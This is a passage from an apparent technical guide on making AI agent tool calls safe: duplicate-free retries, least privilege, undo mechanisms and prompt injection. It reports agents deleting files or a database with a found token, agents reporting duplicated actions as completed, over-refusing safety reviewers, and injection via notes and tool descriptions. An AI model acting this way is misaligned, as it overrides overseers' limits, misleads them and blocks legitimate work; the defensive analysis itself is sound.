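*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this rule into a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a read-back to check whether the call took effect. The result can be yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper resends the call only after a no. The read-back has to check a record's contents, not just its existence, because a server can fail halfway and leave an invoice without an amount.

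They tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate side effect. Other faults, such as stale reads, became more frequent as timeouts did.

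| Chance of a timeout | Customer task, no wrapper | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, no wrapper | Invoice task, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 20% | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| 35% | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault level, the wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. To find out which part of the wrapper helped, Mansoor and colleagues reran the customer task at the middle fault level with a third version that checked but never resent calls.

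| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Resends without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Checks, never resends | 80% | 20% |
| Checks, then resends if needed | 72% | 28% |

The improvement comes from checking. The difference between the two versions that check may well be due to chance, although each resend could create another duplicate.

The comparison favors the wrapper because the plain agent was instructed to retry without checking, and a capable model might have checked on its own. The researchers also wrote the read-backs by hand for two simple tasks, while a company would have to write its own for every tool that changes something.

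### A charge that lands late

An accurate read-back can still lead to a double charge, for example if the assistant's first request is stuck in a queue on its way to the payment system.

| Time | What happens | Without a key | With the same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The host sends the charge | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 30 s | The host stops waiting | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
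| 40 s | A read-back finds no charge | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 45 s | The assistant sends the charge again | Ames pays 1,200 euros | Ames pays 1,200 euros, and the server records the key |
| 90 s | The first request gets through | Ames pays another 1,200 euros | The server finds the key and returns the earlier result |

An idempotency key is a label the caller sends with a request so that the server acts only once on requests with the same label. Like Birrell and Nelson's call number, it lets the server recognize repeats, but it stays the same when the caller makes a new request for the same purpose.

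The server may still be working on the first request when the second arrives. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft web standard, recommends that the server then refuse the second request with a 409 (conflict) error. The assistant should wait, then send the same request again with the same key. Once the first request has finished, the server answers the retry with the first request's result, so Ames pays only once.

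The key has to stay the same when the model rewrites a call. An ordinary program resends a saved message, but a model writes the call again, and tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that the model may round a number or add a field it left out before. If the host computes the key from the request's text, any such change gives the second request a different key, and it goes through as a new charge. The host should instead derive the key from the action that must happen once, such as paying invoice `inv_7f3k9q`, and save it before the first attempt. A key made from Ames's name and the amount would be too broad, because it could block an identical charge for December.

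If the model changes the amount but the host keeps the same key, a server that follows the draft refuses the request. Stripe also refuses it, and tells developers to find out what happened to the original request before sending a corrected charge under a new key.

Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. An agent that pauses overnight for someone's approval could resend a charge after either window has closed. Once Stripe's window has passed, Stripe tells developers to look up the charge instead of retrying with the old key or a new one, and to contact support if the lookup doesn't show what happened.

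An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the assistant may still not know whether the first one worked. Stripe stores the 500 errors it returns, so a retry with the same key gets the same error even if Ames has paid. The assistant then also has to look up the payment's status.

### Twelve faults in six simulated services

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Jiapeng Li of Microsoft measured how well agents handle these situations. Li built LIMBO, a simulator with six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In 25,930 runs, agents based on nine recent models attempted everyday jobs such as billing several customers and notifying finance. LIMBO injected a fault into a chosen call and recorded every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

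The twelve faults, two of which share a row, were these.

| What the agent saw | What had happened | What recovers exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The call never ran | Check, then repeat |
| Timeout | It ran, and the reply got lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Repeat with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | It ran between 40 seconds and 2 hours later | Repeat with the same key |
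| Timeout on a batch | Half of the batch ran | Check, then send the missing half |
| Error 500 | It never ran | Check, then repeat |
| Error 500 | It ran | Check, then move on |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it ran twice | Send a key with the first request |
| Busy (503) or too many requests (429) | It didn't run | Wait, then repeat |
| Busy, every time | It didn't run | Stop and report |
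| Error 400, because a field has a new name | It didn't run | Correct the arguments |

Li also proved two propositions about them. The first is that when a call has no key and isn't idempotent, no recovery policy that relies only on what the agent can observe can both guarantee finishing the job if the server never runs the request and avoid duplicating the effect if the server runs it late. Suppose the call times out. A policy that always finishes the job in the first case, say within ten minutes, has to resend the request, since nothing else would produce the effect. Now suppose the delay in the second case is longer than ten minutes plus any lag before new records become visible. Until the agent resends, every read-back gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent resends in the second case too. The server then runs the original request as well, and the effect happens twice.

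Checking cannot guarantee exactly-once execution if a request can stay in transit indefinitely. A policy that never risks a duplicate must therefore sometimes leave the job unfinished. If the service has a known limit on the delay, the agent can avoid this problem by waiting until the limit has passed and then checking.

The second proposition is that idempotency keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once. Suppose the service carries out the request for each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If the agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer, the request takes effect at least once. It also takes effect at most once, because every copy carries that key, including any still in transit. Real services meet these conditions only partly, since keys expire and Stripe returns a saved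 500 error when the agent retries with the same key.

### How often agents duplicated an action

The six strongest models duplicated 0.5% of writes (calls that change something) when the reply to a timed-out request was lost. They nearly always checked before repeating a call. The duplication rate was 8% when the server returned a 500 error although the write had succeeded, 56% when the request was still in transit, and 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

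Each rate covers only cases where the fault occurred. If one write in 10,000 stayed in transit past its timeout, a company making 4,000 writes a day would see this fault about every two and a half days and a duplicate every four or five days.

The 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's services accept keys, rather than differences between the models. Only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted them. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%, because an agent that sees a success has no reason to do anything further. On requests still in transit, the six strongest models differed more, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Agents that never sent the request again almost never caused a duplicate. Some asked a simulated operator, who knew the actual outcome and answered after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had arrived.

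Reading data back to check whether a write took effect could make duplicates more likely. After faults in which the call took effect, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of the writes that they could check but not label with a key, because they relied on a check that couldn't detect a delayed request. They duplicated 13% of the writes that they had no way to check, because they usually asked the operator instead.

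Li then changed the API so that every write accepted a key, and changed nothing else. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault. Resending a delayed request with its original key never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates among delayed requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one. A host can prevent both mistakes by attaching the keys itself.

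Changes to the host alone helped much less. With a wrapper modelled on Mansoor and colleagues', the share of clean runs, meaning those without a duplicate or an omission, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest of the four models. Three commercial hosts performed about as well as a minimal one. A host can also make results worse. Many software libraries silently retry a failed request, and when Li imitated this, the share of clean runs fell from 72% to 50% because the library repeated the call before the model saw any error.

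In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Some of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, because a request that the network delivers twice produces no error. But an agent that resends a request after a timeout knows that the first request's outcome was in doubt, and the timeout and resend also appear in the host's log.

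Every instruction in the main experiment asked for each action to happen exactly once. Li repeated runs for six of the models without that request. On faults where a check could settle the outcome, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones. Because the services were simulated and Li chose the delays, the figures are better evidence of which remedies work than of how often real companies need them.

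### Waiting instead of using keys

Waiting is the only remedy for a delayed request that needs neither a key nor a person. Li tested hosts that held a repeated call until a set time after the original, then checked whether the effect had occurred and let the repeat through only if it had not. In one version, every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, with a median of 6 minutes. The table shows the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once and the average simulated length of a run.

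| Policy | 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the host | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

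If a service guarantees that no request takes longer than two minutes, waiting adds little delay, and it did slightly better here than using keys. Without such a guarantee, even waiting an hour did worse than using keys. Agents that chose their own waiting time chose badly. In the main experiment, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records take a few minutes to update. They waited for that update but didn't allow for the possibility that the original request hadn't run yet.

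### What a better model can fix

A better model helps when a reply is lost, a 500 error is misleading or a batch is left half-finished, because the model can find out what happened by checking immediately and interpreting the result correctly. For these faults, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates in Li's analysis, and differences between APIs accounted for 30%. A better model can also correct bad arguments, stop when it lacks permission, and report that a charge is uncertain.

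For requests that were still in transit or that the network delivered twice, the API accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. A model can only leave a delayed request alone and ask someone. It can guard against double delivery only by sending a key with the first request, and the server has to accept keys. Li proposes that MCP add a standard argument for keys, a way to check every write, and published limits on delays. MCP currently has only `idempotentHint`, which describes a tool but doesn't make it safer to repeat.

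Until there is a new standard, the company can add keys to `create_invoice` and `create_charge` if it runs its own accounting server, and have the host supply them. Mail services often have no such option, so when `send_email` times out, the host has to risk either a duplicate or an omission. It can make that choice separately for each kind of message. Finance will barely notice a second copy of the monthly summary, so the host can let the assistant resend it. A second payment demand to Ames is more embarrassing, so the assistant should not resend it and should tell the user that it doesn't know whether the first arrived.

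## Limiting what a call may do and making it possible to undo

An idempotency key ensures that the payment service charges Ames only once. It doesn't help if the assistant should have charged Boyd, because the service will also carry out a mistaken call exactly once. The company can defend against mistaken calls without relying on the model's judgement by withholding the authority to make them and by setting up its systems so that someone can reverse the effects.

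### Authority that fits the task

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program should have only the privileges its job requires, which engineers call the principle of least privilege. An agent can do anything its credentials permit, so applying the principle mostly means restricting those credentials.

A host usually shows that it has permission by sending an access token, a secret string, with each call. The token has scopes, labels for the kinds of operation it permits. With only the scope `invoices:read`, the assistant can look up what Ames owes, but the accounting server will refuse to let it issue an invoice. Scopes are often broad. One called `invoices:create` would normally cover every customer and any amount, so the server needs further rules to limit a run to three customers.

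Credentials can also be set to expire quickly. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it the next day. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion would have failed if that token had expired. But expiry does little to prevent an agent's mistakes while a token is still valid, since that deletion took nine seconds.

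Some researchers want permissions for each piece of data. PL Perspectives, a blog about programming languages, describes a system called AC4A that arranges tools and data in hierarchies, like files in folders. The agent has to request read or write access to each resource, and the software around it blocks everything else. The blog warns that a model may infer what it isn't allowed to read. For instance, an assistant that can't open Ames's discount agreement could calculate the discount from the hours worked and the total on an old invoice.

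### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a subtler problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

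The customer had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler's own work didn't require changing it. The damage happened because the compiler used its own authority for a purpose the customer had chosen. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Agents are easy to confuse in this way because they take instructions from text. Boyd can't edit the company's invoices but the assistant can, so Boyd tries to use the assistant's authority by writing a note that asks any AI system to halve the bill. If the assistant obeys, the accounting server receives an ordinary call with valid credentials. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about a user who tells an agent to read their emails and do the tasks in them, since anyone who can email that user can then give the agent instructions. The paper suggests recording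 where each instruction came from, so that the host can tell whose authority it carries.

A server can be a confused deputy too. The accounting server probably has full access to its own database. If it uses that access to answer requests without checking which records the assistant is allowed to see, the assistant can obtain any customer's records.

### Permissions for identities and for objects

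Tymshare's operating system recorded what each program could do based on the program's identity. The compiler had permission to write in the directory, and that permission applied no matter which file name it received or who supplied the name.

Hardy favoured using capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object that also serves as permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer had no capability for the billing file and so couldn't have passed one on. The compiler would have used its own capability for the statistics and the customer's for the output, with no chance of mixing up the two.

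In the invoicing run, the host could give the assistant a capability to issue one invoice to each of the three customers, instead of general permission to use `create_invoice`. A planted instruction to invoice a fourth customer would then fail. Boyd's own note could still change the amount of Boyd's bill, because the assistant needs authority to issue that bill. To prevent this, the capability would also have to specify the amount.

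Capabilities are harder to track and withdraw than permissions based on a list of identities. A company with such a list can easily look up who may cancel an invoice and remove a name. With capabilities, it has to trace who received each reference, and it can withdraw one only if the server has a way to switch it off. Language models add another difficulty because they handle references as text, which they may copy into an email. The host can avoid this by keeping the real references from the model and giving it labels, such as "invoice A", that work only within the run.

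### The 2026 changes to MCP authorization

MCP builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token to the host. As with a capability, whoever holds an access token can usually use it, but a single token often covers a whole account.

Model Context Protocol announced six changes to this process in the May release candidate for the July 2026 version.

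| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The host checks which authorization server sent a login response | To prevent "mix-up" attacks, in which a host confuses one authorization server with another and may send a login code to an attacker |
| The host ties its registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them | To make the host register again if a service moves to another authorization server |
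| The host states what type of application it is | To stop authorization servers from treating desktop programs as websites and rejecting their logins |
| The specification explains how to request refresh tokens | To let a host replace expired access tokens without another login |
| The specification clarifies how scopes accumulate | To settle what happens when a host asks for more permissions partway through its work |
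| The specification clarifies the address for discovery | To help hosts find a server's login settings |

Mix-up attacks are a particular concern for MCP because one host often connects to many servers. The other changes mostly make logins more reliable, and none ensures that a token is narrow. Step-up authorization, which means asking for more scopes midway, does suit least privilege, since the assistant could start with read access and request `invoices:create` only when it was ready to bill. But if the scopes accumulate, the host has to drop the extra ones when the invoices are done, or the assistant will still have them while it writes the email. Refresh tokens make short-lived access practical in long runs, but they last longer themselves, so the host should keep them out of the model's text.

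### Fixed rules outside the model

Brooker argued in *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026) that prompts and similar techniques help an agent succeed but are not enough to make it safe. For example, a company can write in the prompt that the assistant must never refund more than a customer paid, but the assistant may still do it. People want agents because agents find their own ways around obstacles, and it's hard to guarantee what such a program won't try.

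Brooker proposed putting the agent in a "box", a layer of ordinary code that controls which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. The agent's environment can send network traffic only to a gateway, which enforces the rules. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway, but his argument doesn't depend on the product.

His example is a shop where no refund may exceed the original price and each order may have only one refund. The shop then can't refund more than the total price of its orders, whatever text reaches the model. The sample code in his article is weaker because it permits any refund below 500 and doesn't count them, so an agent could issue 100 refunds of 499 each, costing the shop 49,900. The gateway would also need a record of earlier refunds to enforce the limit of one per order.

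### Deriving the rules from the task

A fixed rule has to suit every run, so it can miss errors in a particular one. If the company caps invoices at 5,000 euros, the assistant can still bill Ames 4,800 euros for 1,200 euros of work. The instruction for the November run calls for only one invoice for each of three customers and one email to finance, so the rules for that run could be much tighter. But an employee who wrote such rules for every run would soon spend more time on them than the assistant saves.

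Adam and colleagues build on earlier systems, including Conseca, that have a language model write the rules from the user's request and other trusted information. The model writes the rules without seeing Boyd's note, so the note can't influence them. The model may still misread the request, for example by allowing email to anyone in the company when the user meant only finance.

Enforcing rules also requires accurate information about the tools. The host can't enforce "no network traffic" if a tool's description doesn't mention that the tool sends data over the network. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that gets this information from a tool's code.

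1. An analysis program follows data through the code, from the tool's inputs to any function that writes a file, opens a network connection or has another outside effect. It lists these effects in a synopsis. The researchers tried it on a `write_file` tool to which they had added hidden usage statistics, and the synopsis showed that information about the file's content also reached the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps effects in small sandboxes. Each sandbox accepts limits for a single call, such as the one folder where the tool may write.
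3. A second analysis checks that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that nothing in the code can alter the limits.
4. When the model requests the tool, the host compares the synopsis with the rules for that call. If the tool has an effect that the rules forbid and no sandbox controls, the host blocks the call before it starts.
5. Otherwise, the host sends the limits along with the call, and the sandbox stops any effect that exceeds them.

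The rules can differ from one call to the next. For example, the host may let `write_file` run and send its statistics over the network when the code is open source, but block the tool when the code is confidential.

The researchers tested three situations, each with one version the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect. In one situation, the agent published a project to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and in the unwanted version the project included a secret key. They recorded conversations with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

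| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These six cases illustrate the design but don't establish a success rate. The researchers replayed recorded messages, so the agents couldn't react to a refusal, and the test doesn't show whether a blocked agent would have finished in another way. The researchers also assumed the rules were right. In practice, a company would need the tool's source code and proof that the server runs that same code. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect more mistaken refusals with Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use.

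### When rules block legitimate work

The fixed sandbox in the Brown test blocked a user-requested change to a settings file because such changes are usually harmful. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable protections that get in their way like this. Their own prototype can still only allow or block a website's whole domain, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network without also letting it publish them.

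*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a related drawback on 82 engineering assignments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it kept working after each failed check, but did much worse when a safety reviewer could reject actions as unsafe. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about as well with the reviewer as without it. The reviewer judged each action separately, so the results are evidence about mistaken or unhelpful refusals in general, not about fixed rules like Brooker's.

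A company can estimate whether a rule prevents enough harm to justify the good runs it blocks. Suppose that, as before, the assistant saves 4 euros per run and a wrong invoice costs 200 euros. If a new rule blocks one good run in 20 and an employee has to do that job by hand, the rule costs 20 cents per run on average. It pays for itself if it prevents at least one wrong invoice in every 1,000 runs. A rule against emailing the customer list to strangers has a much lower threshold, because a single leak would cost 50,000 euros.

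### What it takes to undo a call

Some harmful calls will satisfy every rule, so it also matters whether anyone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or program undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every edit may meet the first condition and fail the other two.

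A refund fails the third. Suppose the assistant charges Ames twice and the company returns 1,200 euros four days later. In the meantime, Ames may have missed a rent payment or paid an overdraft fee. The refund is a new transfer that offsets the first. Likewise, an apology is a second message that can't make the reader forget the first. If the assistant has emailed the customer list to a stranger, deleting the message from the server doesn't help once the stranger has read it.

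Engineers call a refund or a credit note a compensating action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to use them in *Sagas* (1987). A program divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if Ames has closed the card that should receive the refund.

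Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by how fully someone could recover from a call. They labelled 333 tools as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the worst class, which includes delivering content to outsiders, and 31 in the class for changes that can be reversed exactly. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts and 67 were more pessimistic. The exact shares are unreliable, but a company shouldn't assume that it can undo most of what its agents change.

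### Previews, copies, delays and backups

In a preview, the server lists what a call would change without changing anything. If the assistant asks to cancel "Ames's invoices", a preview can show that the call would cancel ten years of them. The records may change between the preview and the real call, so the server should note which version it used and refuse the call if they have changed since.

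Working on a copy, such as the duplicate accounts described earlier, protects the originals only if nothing in the copy leads back to them.

Delayed deletion hides a record at first and erases it later. Railway extended it to its API after the PocketOS incident. An agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to shorten the delay or erase hidden records early.

Backups protect against mistakes that people notice late, but only if the agent can't delete or overwrite them, so they should be stored in a separate place and need separate credentials. The company also has to practise restoring from them, because a backup job can fail for months without anyone noticing.

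Undoing an agent's action can erase changes that other people made later. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an earlier version of a file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had added later. An undo operation should therefore check for later changes before it overwrites anything.

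### A lost television season and 48,000 lost files

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. According to Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) relayed *Aftonbladet*'s report that hundreds of days of work were gone, but called the claim that an AI agent was responsible disputed.

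The broadcaster, TV4, denied the claim. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation attributed the deletion to human error and found no AI involvement. The programme director said that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

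An agent does seem to have caused the other loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, though the evidence is a Reddit post by the developer that has since been deleted.

As a precaution, the agent was supposed to make and test repairs in a "mirror" copy of the developer's project without touching the originals, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). The first ten jobs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to other locations. These junctions led to the live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent wrote a cleanup script that followed them. The script deleted about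 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

The project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files, was on the same computer. The deletion destroyed the stored contents but left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

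A backup stored elsewhere would have limited this loss too. The mirror also failed as a safeguard because the agent's account could still delete the originals. If the company had given the script an account with write access only to the mirror, Windows would have blocked deletions outside it, even though the script followed the pointers. A preview could also have caught the mistake by showing over 55,000 deletions when the developer expected 7,300.

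### Transactions that hold back some calls

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions. A program makes several changes provisionally and then either commits them, which makes them all permanent, or aborts, which discards them all. Transactions would suit the invoicing run, except that aborting one can't recall an email the program has already sent.

For agents, Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed in *GoEX* (2024) that people could check actions after the fact, as long as the system could undo them or confine the damage. Systems from 2026 pay more attention to actions that nobody can undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat calls in three ways:

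- **Reversible calls** run immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix runs their compensating actions.
- **Calls that can wait**, such as changes to local files, take effect only when the transaction commits.
- **Irreversible calls**, such as emails and bank transfers, also wait for the commit, and Atomix discards them if the transaction aborts.

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car, and the traveller never gets a false confirmation.

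The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensating actions alone | 400 |
| Going back to a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods prevented all the mistaken emails but needed 30 to 50 lines of code for the tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on the person who classifies the tools.

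Atomix has less of an advantage in recovering from faults. When researchers made 30% of calls fail in a simulated shop, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for going back to a checkpoint and at most 2 for each of the other methods.

Holding calls back has limits. An agent can't hold back an email if it needs Ames's reply to continue. And if a transaction contains several irreversible calls, Atomix must release them one at a time, so the mail server may reject Boyd's invoice after Ames's has been sent. Atomix then retries a limited number of times, stops, and records which messages went out.

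*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a system that checks the whole task before committing it. The system applies file changes to a hidden copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which data each result came from, so it can block a message derived from a secret even if the agent has paraphrased the secret. In one test, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. Cordon discarded the pending deletions because they exceeded its limit.

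The researchers tested an agent on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, it completed the harmful action in all of them. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so Cordon probably wouldn't do as well on arbitrary risky tasks.

On the risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and received it, because of the wait for approval. Excluding that wait, runs under Cordon took 25% to 28% less time than unprotected ones, even though its checks took up 22% to 23% of the running time. Cordon saved time by cutting harmful runs short, so it may not speed up harmless tasks. It didn't noticeably stop the agent from completing harmless tasks drawn from two standard benchmarks. The agent's score went from 87.5% to 90.0% on one, a difference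 the researchers attribute to chance, and stayed at 100% on the other.

Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind uses recovery to help agents finish their work. It saves the agent's text and files together at each step, so an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier step with notes on what it has already tried. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, this method solved more tasks than carrying on, starting again or adding the safety reviewer. But it restores only the files in the workspace and can't undo a network request. Wang and colleagues compared several such systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found the same limit in all of them. Once a call has changed an outside service, undoing the change depends on what that service allows.

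### Permissions for the November invoices

The table below applies these methods to the invoicing run. The assistant's token expires after 15 minutes, and the host derives the rules from the user's instruction before the assistant reads any customer data.

| Tool | Authority in this run | Check outside the model | Remedy for a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_unbilled_work` | Read November's work for Ames, Boyd and Cole | The server leaves out all other customers and months | None needed in the accounts, but a later call could leak what the assistant read |
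| `create_invoice` | Issue one invoice to each of the three | The server compares the amount with the unbilled work and waits ten minutes before sending | Cancel within ten minutes, or issue a credit note afterwards |
| `cancel_invoice` | Cancel invoices from this run that the server hasn't sent | The server checks the invoice against the run's own list | Issue the invoice again |
| `send_email` | Send one message to finance | The host fills in the address, checks the total against its log, and waits until the invoices have gone out | Send a correction, which can't recall the first message |
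| `create_charge` | None | The host doesn't offer the tool, and the token lacks the scope | Not applicable |
| Deleting records or backups | None | Backups need a credential that the host doesn't have | Restore from the backup |

Under these rules, Boyd's note can't halve the bill, because the server rejects any amount that doesn't match the recorded work. A planted instruction can't get the customer list sent to a stranger either, because the only email goes to finance. If the assistant wrongly invoices Cole, the company can cancel the invoice within ten minutes without leaving a trace outside the accounts.

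The checks depend on the record of unbilled work being correct, so if an employee has entered 100 hours instead of 10, the server will accept the inflated invoice. The rules also block invoices that differ from the record for a good reason. If the company has promised Ames a discount, the server will reject the correct amount until an employee changes the record or approves an exception.

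## Treating what comes back as untrusted

Anyone who can write part of a result can write part of the model's input. In the November run, the assistant reads Boyd's note and may try to halve the bill, even though its permissions prevent it from making that change.

### Why data can act as an instruction

Ordinary software mostly keeps code and data apart. An accounting program that stores Boyd's note as a comment will never execute it, whatever it contains. An SQL injection attack works when a program mixes the two by pasting a customer's input straight into a database command, and the database runs part of the input as code. Programmers know to prevent this by having the program send the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input.

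Nobody has found a reliable way to make language models separate instructions from data. The host labels each message by its origin, but the model reads the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches models to give some labels more weight than others, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection after SQL injection, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that they do so regardless of the source. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse".

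To inject a prompt through a result, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, such as an email, a web page or a comment field in a database. The text may instruct the agent to make a call the user never requested, or to change the values in one the user did. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. If Boyd's note falsely states that the company has agreed to a half-price rate, an assistant that relies on it will make the wrong call even if its reasoning is sound.

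An attacker can also put hostile instructions in a tool's description. The model reads every description, so these instructions can affect it even if it never calls that tool. For example, a free currency converter could come with a description that also tells models how to handle invoices. The MCP hints don't help here, because a dishonest server writes those too. But descriptions are few and rarely change, so a company can have someone check each one before the host offers the tool. The host can then store the approved text and drop the tool if the server later sends something different.

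Researchers test the two routes separately. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), the benchmarks MCPTox and ASB include malicious tools, while AgentDojo plants instructions in the results of legitimate ones. Most of the measurements below come from AgentDojo or benchmarks built like it, so they provide little evidence about hostile tool descriptions.

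### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

Besides email, stolen data can leave through a request for a web address, an image that the host loads, or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such thefts, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took. When users combine tools from different suppliers themselves, no single vendor can do that.

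The risk therefore depends on the whole set of connected tools. A tool that searches email is harmless if the agent can do nothing else. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an ordinary calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. There was nothing wrong with the calendar server itself, so a reviewer who examined it alone would have approved it.

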